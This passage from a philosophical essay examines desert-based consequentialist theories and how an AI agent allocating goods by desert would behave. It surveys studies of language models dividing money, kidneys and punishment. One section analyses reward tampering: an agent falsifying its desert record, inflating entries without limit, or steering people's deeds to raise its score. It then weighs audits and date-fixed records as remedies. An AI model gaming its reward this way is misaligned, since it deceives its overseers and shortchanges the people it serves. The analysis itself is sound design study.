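Kagan considers any theory with this kind of indeterminacy "logically unfit." Skow is less sure, because how we ought to treat someone can be indeterminate for ordinary reasons. If I promise you a red rose and bring one on the border between red and orange, it may be indeterminate whether I kept my promise. He is more worried about a case where Frank loves Stella and she hates him. If she deserves love, then Frank is treating her rightly, so he deserves love, so she is treating him wrongly and deserves hate. If she deserves hate, similar reasoning implies that she deserves love. The theory therefore implies that Frank and Stella's situation is impossible, when it plainly is possible.

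A record that updates step by step, using the desert levels from the previous step, would always contain some answer, but this doesn't solve the problem. When Frank and Stella love each other, a record that starts with both deserving love never changes, and neither does one that starts with both deserving hate, so the answer depends entirely on the initial entries. When Frank loves Stella and she hates him, a record that starts with both deserving love cycles endlessly through all four combinations of deserved love and hate.

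Skow's solution makes two changes. First, love, desert and conformity to morality all come in degrees from 0 to 1, where loving someone to degree 0 means hating them completely and ½ means indifference. Second, there are other moral requirements that have nothing to do with desert, such as doing no harm. A person deserves love to the degree that she meets all the requirements on average. If f is what Frank deserves and s is what Stella deserves, then

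f = (a + Φ(s, l)) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of other requirements, a is the sum of Frank's scores on them, and l is how much he loves Stella. Φ is his score for loving her as she deserves. It is 1 when l equals s and falls linearly as l moves away from s in either direction, reaching 0 when l is as far from s as it can be. A matching equation gives s.

Suppose there are four other requirements, and Frank and Stella meet them all perfectly. If they love each other completely, the only answer is that both deserve 1. If Frank loves Stella completely and she hates him completely, there is again exactly one answer:

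1. Stella scores 0 for her treatment of Frank, so she deserves 4/5, or 0.8.
2. Frank gives her 1 when she deserves 0.8. He is 0.2 too high, a quarter of the largest possible error of 0.8, so he scores 0.75.
3. Frank deserves (4 + 0.75)/5, or 0.95.

To show that there is always exactly one answer, Skow treats the two equations as a rule that turns any guess about f and s into a new guess. When there are at least four other requirements, applying the rule to two different guesses always shrinks the distance between them by at least a fifth. There can't be two correct answers, because the rule would leave both unchanged and the distance between them would not shrink. Applying the rule repeatedly to any guess leads to the correct answer. In the case of mutual love, a record that wrongly starts both people at 0 moves to 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99, and approaches 1. A record that uses Kagan's rule does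 not recover from a bad first entry.

Skow suspected that a better mathematician could prove the result with fewer than four other requirements, but one is too few for his formula. Suppose Frank and Stella love each other completely and meet the single other requirement. Both can deserve 1, as before. But both can also consistently deserve ½. Complete love is then as far as possible from what each deserves, so each scores 0 for it and 1 for the other requirement, which averages to ½. So desert can depend on how well people treat the deserving, but if this makes up half of what they deserve, the problem returns, because the same facts fit two different levels of desert.

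A consequentialist accepts only one moral requirement, to bring about the best outcome, so she can't add others. Skow suggests that she instead add desert bases, such as being a person or having received less than one deserved in the past. These enter the average in the same way, and Feldman's theory already includes both. So a desert record can give credit for treating others as they deserve, as long as enough of each person's desert comes from something else.

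### Same choices, different reasons

Some theories of duty can't be turned into a reward. Suppose two people each deserve the only available post, and a theory implies that denying it to either is wrong. Every option is then wrong. But an agent that compares a few options by numerical value will always find at least one with no better alternative, and so count it as permissible. Campbell Brown used dilemmas of this kind to argue that some moral theories don't match any ranking of outcomes. Jamie Dreier replied that theories with such dilemmas are implausible. Martin Peterson suggested a circular ranking, in which every option is worse than some alternative, but numerical values can't represent such a ranking.

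People may make the same choice for different reasons. Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, discusses Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee. The gangster does what a just person would do, but not for a just person's reasons. Aristotle would deny that he acts justly, and Kant would deny that he acts from duty. Hurley argues that both philosophers would be judging the action itself. Similarly, someone who believes a truth for bad reasons does not know it.

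Hurley concludes that a ranking of outcomes cannot capture such theories. If the ranking leaves out the agent's reasons, it treats the gangster and the just person alike and so fails to reproduce one of the theory's verdicts. If it ranks "paying for the right reasons" highest, it reproduces that verdict, but only by including the whole theory in the description of the best outcome, so it adds nothing to the theory. One result of any act is that the person has done it, but it doesn't follow that they did it for the sake of that result.

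The gangster's reasons also affect what he would do in other cases. Hurley points out that the gangster might steal the money for the coffee, keep any extra change, or leave without paying if he learned that the security camera was broken. So some differences in reasons are also differences in choices, and the second standard already covers them. The same is true of an official who pays workers only because an auditor checks the record. The third standard adds something only for an agent that would make the right choice in every possible case and still lack the right reason.

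The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies from defenders of rankings. Those who use a ranking only as a tool, as Lazar does, can accept that it misrepresents the original theory's reasons. Dreier argues that two theories that agree in every possible case are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. His argument assumes that a moral theory consists only of its verdicts about what to do, which is unwarranted if reasons matter in themselves.

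Douglas Portmore offers a better reply, which is that a ranking of outcomes can have a deeper explanation. Perhaps we owe people respect, so we ought to prefer outcomes in which we don't use them as mere tools, and we therefore act wrongly if we bring about a different outcome. The theory is still consequentialist because the ranking makes acts right or wrong, though respect for people explains the ranking. Hurley could accept that this theory is coherent and still deny that it is Kant's. Hurley also argues in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing* that philosophers can restate the same views in terms of reasons for action, so being able to express them as rankings of outcomes is no evidence for consequentialism.

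How much this matters for desert depends on which theory the agent should follow. Feldman's theory was consequentialist from the start. On his view, we should give Ann eight units because the world is better when people get what they deserve, and a ranking of outcomes expresses that reason. But we may instead owe Ann thanks because of what she did, whether or not thanking her improves the world. If so, an agent that maximises value may thank her every time, but not because it owes her thanks. A longer record wouldn't change this, because the difference lies in how the agent uses the record.

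Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that consequentialism is compelling only if we think of action as producing outcomes. But punishing someone or keeping a promise seems to be a response to something that has already happened. A consequentialist can try to accommodate such acts by treating some of them as good or bad apart from their effects. But then she admits that there is more to action than producing outcomes, and gives up her reason for being a consequentialist.

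Feldman's theory can avoid this objection, because giving Ann eight units rather than two produces a world in which the worker has what she deserves. A theory that values the eight units more if someone gives them to her in return for her work has more trouble doing so, because it distinguishes her wages from the money she found in the street even if both leave everyone equally well off. So a consequentialist about desert who accepts Muñoz's argument has a reason to agree with Feit and Kershnar that the criminal's car accident is as good as a sentence.

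## Changing what people deserve instead of how they are treated

If a match between welfare and desert is good however it comes about, you can produce one either by giving people what they deserve or by changing them until they deserve what they have. Skarsaune bases an objection on the second method. The objection applies to any theory that ranks outcomes partly by desert, tells us to bring about the best outcome, and allows one person to affect what another deserves.

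### Two people on an island

Happy Nasty and Unhappy Nice live on a desert island. You can't affect their welfare, but you can float them a map to some buried books. Happy Nasty will take Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* and become slightly more virtuous, leaving Unhappy Nice with Donald Trump's *The Art of the Deal*, which will make her slightly less virtuous. Skarsaune calls this a deservingness transfer.

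Skarsaune's values fit a case in which one person has 10 units of welfare and deserves 1, while another has 1 and deserves 10. The transfer changes what they deserve to 2 and 9, respectively. On Skow's function, this improves the outcome.

| | Happy Nasty counts for | Unhappy Nice counts for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Send the map | 4.2 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| Give Unhappy Nice one more unit of welfare | 2.7 | 4.9 | 7.6 |

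The last row is a version of another option Skarsaune considers, floating a first aid kit to Unhappy Nice. A kit worth one unit to her would double her welfare but add less value than the map. The kit becomes the better choice only when it is worth at least about 1.4 units to her.

A larger transfer would be better still. If the two women exchanged characters completely, each would have exactly what she deserved and the total would be 11. The total would also be 11 if they exchanged welfare instead. So the function gives the same value to rewarding Unhappy Nice as to corrupting her until she deserves her misery.

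Skarsaune also describes a society in which the rich live well and the poor scrape by. You can't change how well off anyone is, but you can change what is on state television in a way that will gradually make the rich a little more virtuous and the poor a little less virtuous. If this has no net effect on either group's welfare, these theories imply you should change the programming.

### Why the transfer adds value

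How much does Skow's function rise if a person becomes slightly more deserving while her welfare stays the same? Differentiating with respect to d gives

k·[1 − ln 2 + ln(1 + w/d) − w/(w + d)]

Like the value of a little more welfare, this depends only on the ratio of welfare to desert, but it rises with the ratio instead of falling. With k set to 1:

| Welfare ÷ desert | Value of a little more desert, per unit | Value of a little more welfare, per unit |
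|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 0.09 |

More desert makes a person's existing welfare count for more, so it has the largest effect on someone with a lot of welfare relative to her desert. A small enough transfer of desert to the person with the higher ratio of welfare to desert therefore always increases total value. The function also includes a separate value for being deserving, but this doesn't affect the result because one person gains exactly as much of it as the other loses.

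Kagan's view has the same problem as Skow's, because the map brings each woman's peak closer to the welfare she has. It also improves comparative desert, because the women's departures from what they deserve become smaller. Bell motion adds to the gain. Suppose the peaks are equally high, and Happy Nasty's right slope and Unhappy Nice's left slope both fall from 1.5 to 1.4 as their characters become more alike. Each woman was nine units from her peak and is now eight, so each loss shrinks from 13.5 to 11.2. With fixed slopes, it would shrink only to 12.

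Arrhenius had earlier found a simpler form of the problem in Carlson's formula. With an exponent of 2, someone who has ten units of welfare and deserves twenty counts for 20 − 10² = −80. If she became less virtuous and deserved only ten, she would count for 10. On Carlson's formula, making her less virtuous therefore improves the outcome even if nobody else becomes more virtuous, which is never the case on Skow's. Arrhenius's own two principles avoid this result, but only because they don't compare lives with different desert levels, and deciding whether to send the map requires a theory that does.

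In Adler's example, Sofia has more welfare and Gabriel is more deserving. If they exchange desert levels but keep their welfare, the total rises from 35 to 40, which violates the Pareto principle. Someone who believes in desert can accept that violation and still have trouble with Skarsaune's objection, because it seems perverse to respond to a good man's misfortune by making him less good.

But changing what people deserve to fit their welfare isn't always perverse. Suppose someone has already paid Ann eight units and Bo two, the payments are final, and you have to decide who will do the work. On Skow's function, assigning it to Ann is worth 10.00 and assigning it to Bo is worth 8.07. This seems right, since the person who was paid more should do the work. As with the map, you are changing what people will deserve to fit what they have, but you aren't making either of them a worse person.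 So much of what is wrong with the map is that it corrupts Unhappy Nice. The objection is strongest against theories on which people deserve welfare for their virtue, which most of the theories discussed here assume at least in part.

### Four replies

A desert theorist could add a rule against intentionally making people less deserving. She could then agree that sending the map has the better outcome and still refuse to send it. Skarsaune asks why she would stop at one rule. If corrupting people is wrong regardless of the results, breaking promises and stealing probably are too, so she will end up with something like Ross's list of separate duties. If she bases the rule on respect for people's autonomy, that principle will also forbid many other acts that would make the world better.

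These problems arise only for consequentialists. Ross already accepted several duties, so one more would not trouble him. But the rule is also weak because it leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. If a storm washed the two books ashore with the same effects, we would still have to welcome the storm. Anyone who thinks the result is no improvement, and not just that we shouldn't bring it about, needs a different reply.

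The theorist could instead count corrupting someone as bad in itself when she ranks outcomes. She would have to give less weight to making someone more deserving, or the two would cancel. On Skow's function, a penalty of 2 for each unit of desert removed would block any transfer to a person who has less than about eighteen times what they deserve. No fixed penalty blocks every transfer, because the value of extra desert keeps rising, though slowly, with the ratio of what a person has to what they deserve.

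Skarsaune answers with a case in which nobody corrupts anyone. Some children have a sunny disposition and will enjoy life in most circumstances, while gloomier children won't stay happy for long even when things go well. Suppose a sunny child and a gloomy one each deserve ten units, and will have twelve and six respectively. A teacher has time to improve one child's character by enough to add a unit of desert. On Skow's function, this adds 0.54 if she picks the sunny child and 0.40 if she picks the gloomy one. This is less shocking than the map, since neither child gets worse, but it still seems wrong for teachers and parents to put more effort into some children's characters because those children will be happier anyway.

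Arneson anticipated a related objection, which he credited to Persson. Arneson's view could favour giving a benefit to the less deserving of two people because the other would then become resentful or envious, and so come to deserve the little she has. He called this "weird and counterintuitive". One of his replies was that it is good in itself for people to be deserving, so her becoming less deserving counts against giving the benefit this way. He added that an extra unit of desert is worth more in a sinner than in a saint.

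The reply may work against plans that only make people less deserving, but a transfer leaves the total amount of desert unchanged. Arneson's extra weight for sinners makes the transfer look even better, because the sinner gains. If we add 2√d to each person's value, the map adds 1.68 to the total instead of 1.18. That is slightly more than the 1.67 added by giving Unhappy Nice two more units of welfare, which would triple what she has.

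Arneson's other reply was that it may be impossible to affect what someone else deserves. Skarsaune shows that for this to be true, we would have to give up many familiar desert bases. Parents influence how virtuous their children become, and therefore what good and evil deeds the children do. People also pick up habits of hard work or idleness from those around them. Arneson's base is conscientiousness, a steady disposition to do what one believes is right after making an honest effort to find out. Upbringing affects this too, so he counts only the part that comes from a person's own uncaused free will.

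Arneson doesn't insist that such free will exists. If people can be free even though earlier causes shape their choices, he accepts that we can affect each other's desert and appeals instead to the value of being deserving. If nobody is free, he abandons desert and gives priority to equality or to the badly off.

Even if people have uncaused free will, Arneson's desert base has odd results. A person whose upbringing led them to believe sincerely in Nazi morality, and who tries hard to live by it, would be highly deserving. Someone like the film character Forrest Gump, who is kind without ever thinking about right and wrong, would get no credit for it. Skarsaune imagines each of them permanently alone on an island. If you can send a hammock and a mosquito net to only one of them, Arneson's view implies that it should be the Nazi. Because both are permanently alone, we can't explain our preference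 for rewarding Gump in the usual way, by saying that rewarding kindness encourages it.

Other accounts of moral responsibility give people less credit for what came easily to them. Their defenders can add that we may still admire Gump for his kindness, even if he earns little praise for it. But as Skarsaune points out, a desert theory must either count his kindness towards what he deserves or leave it out. A desert base that nobody else can influence would also exclude Ann's work, since whoever assigned the shifts affected whether she did it.

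Skarsaune mentions that we could also keep desert but remove it from the ranking of outcomes. If we owe Unhappy Nice help because of how she has lived, corrupting her does not fulfil that duty, just as tearing up an IOU does not repay the loan. This seems to me the most natural diagnosis of the island case, though it gives up the project Feldman began of answering the objection from justice within consequentialism.

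### The person and the record

An agent that keeps a record of what people deserve can raise its score by altering the record, without changing anyone's character. Suppose Ann worked, so she deserves eight units and Bo deserves two, but both remain at five. Skow's function gives this outcome a value of 9.46. If the agent instead lists both as deserving five, its score rises to 10.00. This is the same score it would get for giving Ann eight and Bo two, even though Ann still worked and is still three units short.

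The table compares this with two other ways of reaching 10.00. In the last row, the agent influences Bo to do something good, which raises what he deserves by three units, and Ann to do something wrong, which lowers what she deserves by three. The record is accurate.

| What the agent does | Score according to the record | Value according to the deeds |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything as it is | 9.46 | 9.46 |
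| Pays Ann eight and Bo two | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Changes the record to 5 and 5 | 10.00 | 9.46 |
| Leads Bo to do good and Ann to do wrong | 10.00 | 10.00 |

AI safety researchers call the third row's strategy reward tampering, which means interfering with whatever produces the agent's reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The fourth row resembles a different problem, in which agents change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. If a recommendation system is rewarded for how much people like what it shows them, it can do well by making their tastes easier to please. These people really do like what they see, so an accurate survey would not reveal anything wrong, just as an accurate record would not reveal anything wrong with a deservingness transfer.

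Whether an agent would tamper with its record depends partly on how it chooses actions. An agent that compares plans by the score each would produce will favour changing the record if it knows it can. An agent that learns by trial and error may never discover the option, but if it tampers during training and gets a higher reward, training will reinforce the tampering. Vamplew and Foale showed that an agent that relies on past rewards still needs them after training, so the opportunity to tamper lasts longer than it does for ordinary learners.

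How much an agent can gain by falsifying desert levels depends on the formula. On Skow's function, more desert always adds value, so an agent that can edit desert levels has a reason to inflate everyone's. Instead of stopping at 5 and 5, it can write that Ann and Bo each deserve 100, which raises its score to 71, and larger numbers raise it further without limit. With Carlson's formula and exponents of ½ and 2, no false entries could raise the score above 10.5, because the penalty for a shortfall soon outweighs the value of any extra desert.

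### Scoring by deeds

One remedy is to have the agent evaluate plans by what people would actually deserve, according to its best estimate of what they have done. The agent then gains nothing by changing the record, since that doesn't change who worked. Changing the record would usually do harm, because the agent needs it as evidence. The agent therefore has a reason to protect the record from tampering, including its own.

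This is harder to arrange for an agent that learns from rewards. Whoever calculates the rewards can use only what cameras, clerks or witnesses report, and those reports are another record. Keeping that record where the agent can't edit it would help, although the agent might still influence the clerks.

Designers could also have an auditor compare, for example, one record in twenty with independent evidence, correct any false entry and penalise the agent for it. Changing the record to 5 and 5 gains 0.54 if the auditor doesn't check it, so the penalty has to be more than about 10.3 for tampering to lose value on average. If the agent can enter any number, no fixed penalty is large enough on Skow's function, so the designers would also need to limit the size of entries.

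Even perfect knowledge of what people did would not prevent deservingness transfers. In the last row of the table, Ann really did something wrong and Bo really did something good. The agent that caused them to act this way gets full credit for an outcome in which both have what they deserve.

### Fixing desert levels at a date

Designers could also remove the reward for transfers by evaluating every option with the desert levels everyone had on a fixed date. If Happy Nasty deserves 1 and Unhappy Nice deserves 10 on that date, sending the map adds nothing to the value of the outcome, and the first aid kit becomes the better choice. Later changes to the record don't matter either, as long as the agent can't alter the copy made on that date or tamper with evidence about earlier deeds before the copy is made.

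Adler considers avoiding the conflict with the Pareto principle in a similar way, by requiring each person's desert to be the same in every option. He calls this absurd, since people can become more or less deserving while remaining the same people. Fixing a date allows that people can change but ignores the changes.

This can be unfair to people who do good work after the date. Suppose Ann deserves eight units and Bo two on Monday morning, and neither has received anything yet. Bo then does a day's work that earns him eight more, while Ann earns two more for being on call, so by evening they deserve ten each. If the agent divides twenty units using the morning's levels, it gives Ann sixteen and Bo four. Bo gets less than half of what he deserves, and the division is worth 19.06 by their real desert levels, compared with 20.00 for an equal division.

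The agent would also be indifferent to corrupting people as a side effect. It would have no reason to send Unhappy Nice a bad book on its own, but if the easiest way to deliver the first aid kit also delivered the book, it would send both. A theory that values good character would have to count character separately, which again raises the question of how to weigh one person's improvement against another's decline.

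Updating the levels every morning would let later work count, but the plans the agent makes on different days could then conflict. On Monday morning it wants Ann to have sixteen of Tuesday's twenty units, whatever Bo does in the meantime. By Tuesday, it will want to divide them equally. It therefore has a reason on Monday to commit the units to Ann before the update. If designers prevent this by making Monday's agent care about how outcomes will rank under Tuesday's levels, it again has a reason to influence those levels.

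A more limited remedy is to let desert levels change but reward the agent only for the value that payments add. On the island, where nobody's welfare can change, the agent then gains nothing from the map. But elsewhere it can still gain by changing desert levels before it pays, because the value of a payment depends on the recipient's desert. On Skow's function, giving Ann eight units when she has nothing and deserves eight adds 5.55. If the agent first raises her desert to sixteen, either by influencing what she does or by changing the record, the same payment adds 6.49.

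Designers could instead use the desert levels people would have had if the agent had followed some default policy. Bo would then get credit for work he decided to do on his own, and the agent would gain nothing by encouraging Ann to do wrong. But the default is hard to choose. If the default policy offers nobody any work, Ann gets no credit for a job the agent offered her, however well she does it. If the default policy offers her the job, she gets credit for doing it, but Bo gets none if the agent offers it to him instead and he does the same work.

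## What an AI that allocates by desert would do

Even an agent that never alters people or records has to divide goods without knowing for certain what anyone deserves. Suppose its record of who worked is right 80 percent of the time, and today it lists Ann. If she and Bo were equally likely to work, the agent is 80 percent sure that she deserves eight of the ten units and he deserves two. On Skow's function with k set to 1, extra welfare for someone who has x units and deserves d adds value at the rate d/(d + x). For Ann, the expected rate is therefore

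0.8 × 8/(8 + x) + 0.2 × 2/(2 + x)

Bo has the other 10 − x units, and his expected rate is

0.2 × 8/(18 − x) + 0.8 × 2/(12 − x)

The best division makes the two rates equal, which happens when x is about 7.05. Ann gets about 7.05 units and Bo gets about 2.95, although the agent is certain that neither deserves exactly that amount.

| Chance that the record is right | Share of the person it lists | Expected value | What certainty would add |
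|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.00 | 9.46 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 5.74 | 9.48 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 7.05 | 9.67 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 7.57 | 9.82 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

An agent that is unsure who worked gives more equal shares than one that is sure. Someone who saw only the division couldn't tell whether the agent was unsure, or was sure and also cared about equality.

This caution disappears when the good can't be divided. Suppose the ten units come from a single dose of medicine. Giving it to Ann is worth 9.56 if she worked and 6.65 if Bo worked instead. An agent that is 51 percent sure she worked will give her the dose, just as it would if it were certain. Tossing a coin would average the better option with the worse one, so the agent has no reason to do it unless the two are tied.

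### Reasons to watch people

The more an agent already knows about people, the more it gains from a further improvement in the record. Going from 50 to 60 percent accuracy adds 0.02 to the expected value, while going from 90 to 100 percent adds 0.18. The agent may stop in practice because the last few errors are usually the hardest to remove, but under the formula it would still gain from removing them.

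The agent would also sacrifice some of people's welfare for information. Suppose constant surveillance would establish who worked, but would leave less welfare to divide because people dislike being watched. An agent that knows who worked and has 9.35 units to divide does as well as one that has ten units and a record that is 80 percent accurate. It should therefore accept surveillance that reduces welfare by up to 0.65 units, about a fifteenth of the total. A total utilitarian would accept such a loss only if the surveillance did some other good, such as getting more work done.

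An experiment in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, gives people a similar choice. Workers earn money, and spectators redistribute it. A reviewer then sees the resulting division, but not whether merit or luck decided the original earnings. The reviewer can accept the division, or pay a small fee to find out and then revise it. Someone who cared only about equality would have no reason to pay for that information.

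### Making people suffer

Skow's function excludes people who deserve to suffer, so a retributive agent needs another formula, such as w − c·|w − d|, a weighted version of one from Malcai and Segev. Suppose c is 2, Cy has zero welfare and deserves −5, and Ann has the eight units she deserves. Cy counts for −10 now and would count for −5 if the agent made him suffer as he deserves, so punishing him adds 5. Each unit the agent takes from Ann subtracts 3, because it lowers her welfare and leaves her with less than she deserves. The agent will therefore take up to 1.67 units from Ann to make Cy suffer, perhaps through a tax to pay for a prison. Total welfare can fall by as much as 6.67 units without anyone being better off.

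A moderate agent treats zero as the least anyone can deserve, so it leaves Cy where he is. But if Cy had five units, the agent would give up some of Ann's welfare to take them all away. A weight below 1 would stop both agents.

The formula also determines how sure the agent must be before it punishes. Suppose Cy deserves −5 if he is guilty and 5 if he is innocent. If he is guilty, each unit of suffering improves the fit by one unit, which is worth 2, and costs one unit of welfare, for a gain of 1. If he is innocent, each unit of suffering loses 3. The agent gains on average once it is more than 75 percent sure of his guilt. For any c above 1, the threshold is

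(1 + c) / 2c

With c, the weight on desert, at 10, the probability of guilt required for punishment falls to 55 percent. An agent that cares more about desert therefore needs less evidence before it hurts someone. This is because suffering counts against punishment whether or not the person is guilty, and a larger c makes suffering matter less relative to desert. Faced with a hundred people who are each 80 percent likely to be guilty, an agent with c at 2 would punish them all, including about twenty who are innocent.

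Designers can raise the threshold of probable guilt at which the agent punishes by making undeserved suffering count for more than undeserved comfort. They should also avoid rewarding the agent for each day's level of value, because it would then lose reward every day that a probably guilty person went unpunished, and it might punish before better evidence arrived.

### Desert and predicted merit

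Designers looking for existing methods will find many machine learning papers about merit, but the word usually doesn't mean desert there. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a 2016 definition of meritocratic fairness, on which it is unjust to favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one, for instance when making a loan. How qualified people are depends on the reward a lender can expect from choosing them. *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (2021) defines a person's merit as the amount they can be expected to add to the decision-maker's utility. On that definition, a translator who worked hard to learn a language may have little merit because the team already has someone who speaks it.

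Suppose a clinic has one bonus to give. Ann covered the night shifts all winter and retires on Friday. Bo skipped his night shifts but is staying, and a model predicts that the bonus would encourage him to treat fifty more patients. Ann deserves the bonus, but an agent that allocates by predicted merit would give it to Bo. The two standards often agree, because people who worked hard last year tend to work hard next year. An agent could therefore reward predicted merit for a long time before anyone noticed that it wasn't rewarding desert.

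Some of this research is still useful for desert. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) treats people's observable features only as noisy signals of their merit, and calls for experts to specify what the data reveal about it. Ann's blisters are likewise a noisy signal of her work. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) presents a method for predicting an unobserved "desert decision", because the decisions in the data may be unfair. The method needs assumptions about how unfairness distorted the data, and a variable that carries information about the desert decision but plays no part in the distortion. Such a method could help an agent learn from biased pay records, but it would not establish which deeds should earn pay.

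A wrong desert base does more damage than random errors. Suppose Ann does the work every day, and an agent allocates by a record that correctly identifies the worker 80 percent of the time, with independent errors each day. She gets 7.05 units on about four days out of five and 2.95 on the other, an average of 6.23. But if the record counts hours at a desk and Ann works outdoors, it may list Bo as the worker every day, and she will always get 2.95. A bad manager can do the same to one team, but if a thousand employers use the same model, Ann can't escape by changing jobs. An audit that also counts hours at a desk won't detect the error.

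### How people divide money

Economists have tested what people treat as a desert base by letting them redistribute other people's earnings. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), two workers competed for a fixed prize, and a spectator decided how much of the winner's earnings to give to the loser. In some pairs the better performer won, and in others the winner was chosen at random. On a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (everything to one person), spectators in representative American samples left an average inequality of 0.29 when luck decided the winner (about a 65/35 split) and 0.57 when performance did (about 79/21). MBA students left more inequality in both cases, 0.43 and 0.61, but were less sensitive to whether luck or performance had decided the winner.

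Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accepted considerably more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. But in both countries, people accepted far more inequality when it came from merit than when it came from luck. Making redistribution costly hardly affected their choices.

Not everyone shares this view of fairness. In *Fairness Across the World*, a study of 60 countries, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) distinguish meritocrats from egalitarians, who reject inequality whatever its source, and libertarians, who accept it whatever its source. Meritocrats are most common in the West, and the other two views have substantial support in many countries. People around the world also tend to believe that inequality comes more from luck than from merit. An agent trained to imitate people's judgments about real incomes would learn this belief along with their idea of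 fairness, though the belief might be wrong about the incomes the agent has to divide.

### How language models divide money and organs

In experiments, large language models already allocate rewards by desert, but they don't consistently use the same desert base as people. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 55 scenarios about pairs of contestants trying to lift a box. Each contestant's force is their strength multiplied by the percentage of it they use, so a contestant with strength 10 at 40 percent effort and one with strength 5 at 80 percent both exert a force of 4. When asked to award each contestant a bonus from 0 to 10, people gave more to the weaker one who tried harder, while the models gave the two similar amounts.

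Effort predicted people's bonuses almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 when the pair failed and 0.97 when they succeeded. Force was the best predictor of all three models' bonuses, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.95. GPT-4's bonuses still correlated with people's at 0.65 after failures and 0.81 after successes, so a casual comparison might have missed that force predicted GPT-4's bonuses better than effort did. These are old models, and newer ones may differ.

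*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 newer models on requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models divided $10,000 among several applicants, whose need came from bad luck, their own choices, or a stigmatised cause such as heavy drinking. Applicants with bad luck got $469 more on average than those whose own choices caused the problem, who in turn got $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause. Applicants with a stigmatised cause got $795 more if they were doing something about it, such as getting sober. These differences are large, since an equal share among five applicants would be $2,000.

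Lukk concludes that the models reproduce human judgments about who deserves help. No people divided the money in this experiment, so the conclusion relies on earlier surveys. The drinking cases are weak evidence that the models allocate by desert, because a model might give less to someone who is still drinking if it predicts that the money will do less good. One rent applicant was laid off after months of weak sales, and another quit in the hope of finding something better. The $469 is better evidence because the reason someone left a job is a weaker clue than drinking to how they will use the money.

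Models behave very differently when the good is a kidney. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) adapted an earlier study of people's judgments to test 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. Two patients need the same kidney, and one of them used to drink heavily, smoke or take drugs. Among people, 67.6 percent gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, 3.2 percent gave it to the other patient, and the rest chose at random. Models chose the patient without the habit only 9.4 percent of the time with extended reasoning and 24.7 percent without it. Nearly all the models usually chose at random.

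In a related set of cases, the models held patients about as responsible for their behaviour as people did (4.43 out of 5, compared with 4.42), but rated it much more unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9). In most cases where a model judged a patient highly responsible and still chose at random, it acknowledged the responsibility in its written reasoning and set it aside for the sake of fairness. A desert maximiser would do the opposite and give the kidney to whichever patient it judged slightly more deserving.

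An earlier experiment seems to conflict with this. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that models preferred patients who drank less, and that the models rarely tossed a coin even when they could. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the cases in their later study made the patients otherwise identical and equalised the medical effects of the habit. If so, models in the earlier experiment may have favoured light drinkers for their better transplant prospects rather than their desert. The hip replacement cases, in which smoking complicates recovery but doesn't cause the disease, weakly suggest the same. One Claude model without extended reasoning chose at random in every kidney and lung trial but favoured the non-smoker in 85 percent of hip trials. Most models changed much less, and the average difference was not statistically significant.

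Models were also more sensitive than people to whether a patient could have known the risk. Models without extended reasoning favoured the other patient 37.4 percent of the time when the patient with the habit knew about the danger, but only 12.6 percent when that patient had no easy way to find out. People's answers barely changed. The models' answers here were closer than people's to the view, held by some philosophers, that you must be responsible for whatever makes you deserving.

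### Punishment in experiments

Some games let a player give up money to punish someone. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) uses a typical version. One player divides $30 with a second player, and an observer can accept the division and collect $10, or spend part of the $10 to wipe out the divider's earnings. The second player gains nothing from the punishment, so it only destroys money, as when the retributive agent taxed Ann to punish Cy.

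*Outraged AI* (2025) compares people with four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, in a game where players can punish unfair divisions. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more often as divisions became more unfair, whereas the models' rate of punishment jumped as soon as a division moved from 15/15 to 16/14 and stayed high up to 20/10. The models were also less sensitive to the cost of punishing. An agent that punished according to desert should distinguish someone who took one unit too many from someone who took five.

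Models are less punitive when they can reward instead. In the group games in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that in another group game, some agents punished whoever contributed most conspicuously, right at the start and regardless of the players' history. This punishment had either no desert base or a perverse one, in which players deserve punishment for contributing.

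A model may also use a desert base that nobody chose. In a pilot experiment for *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models imagined giving money to a person who had commented on a man and a woman, one of whom might be a doctor. Claude gave 15 cents if the person had said the two were equally likely to be doctors, and nothing if the person had said the man, who had performed surgery, was more likely. GPT-4o gave almost the same amount in both cases. People also gave less to the person who favoured the man, so Claude showed the human tendency in an extreme form. An employer who asked such a model to divide bonuses might not expect remarks like this to affect them.

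### What developers tell their models

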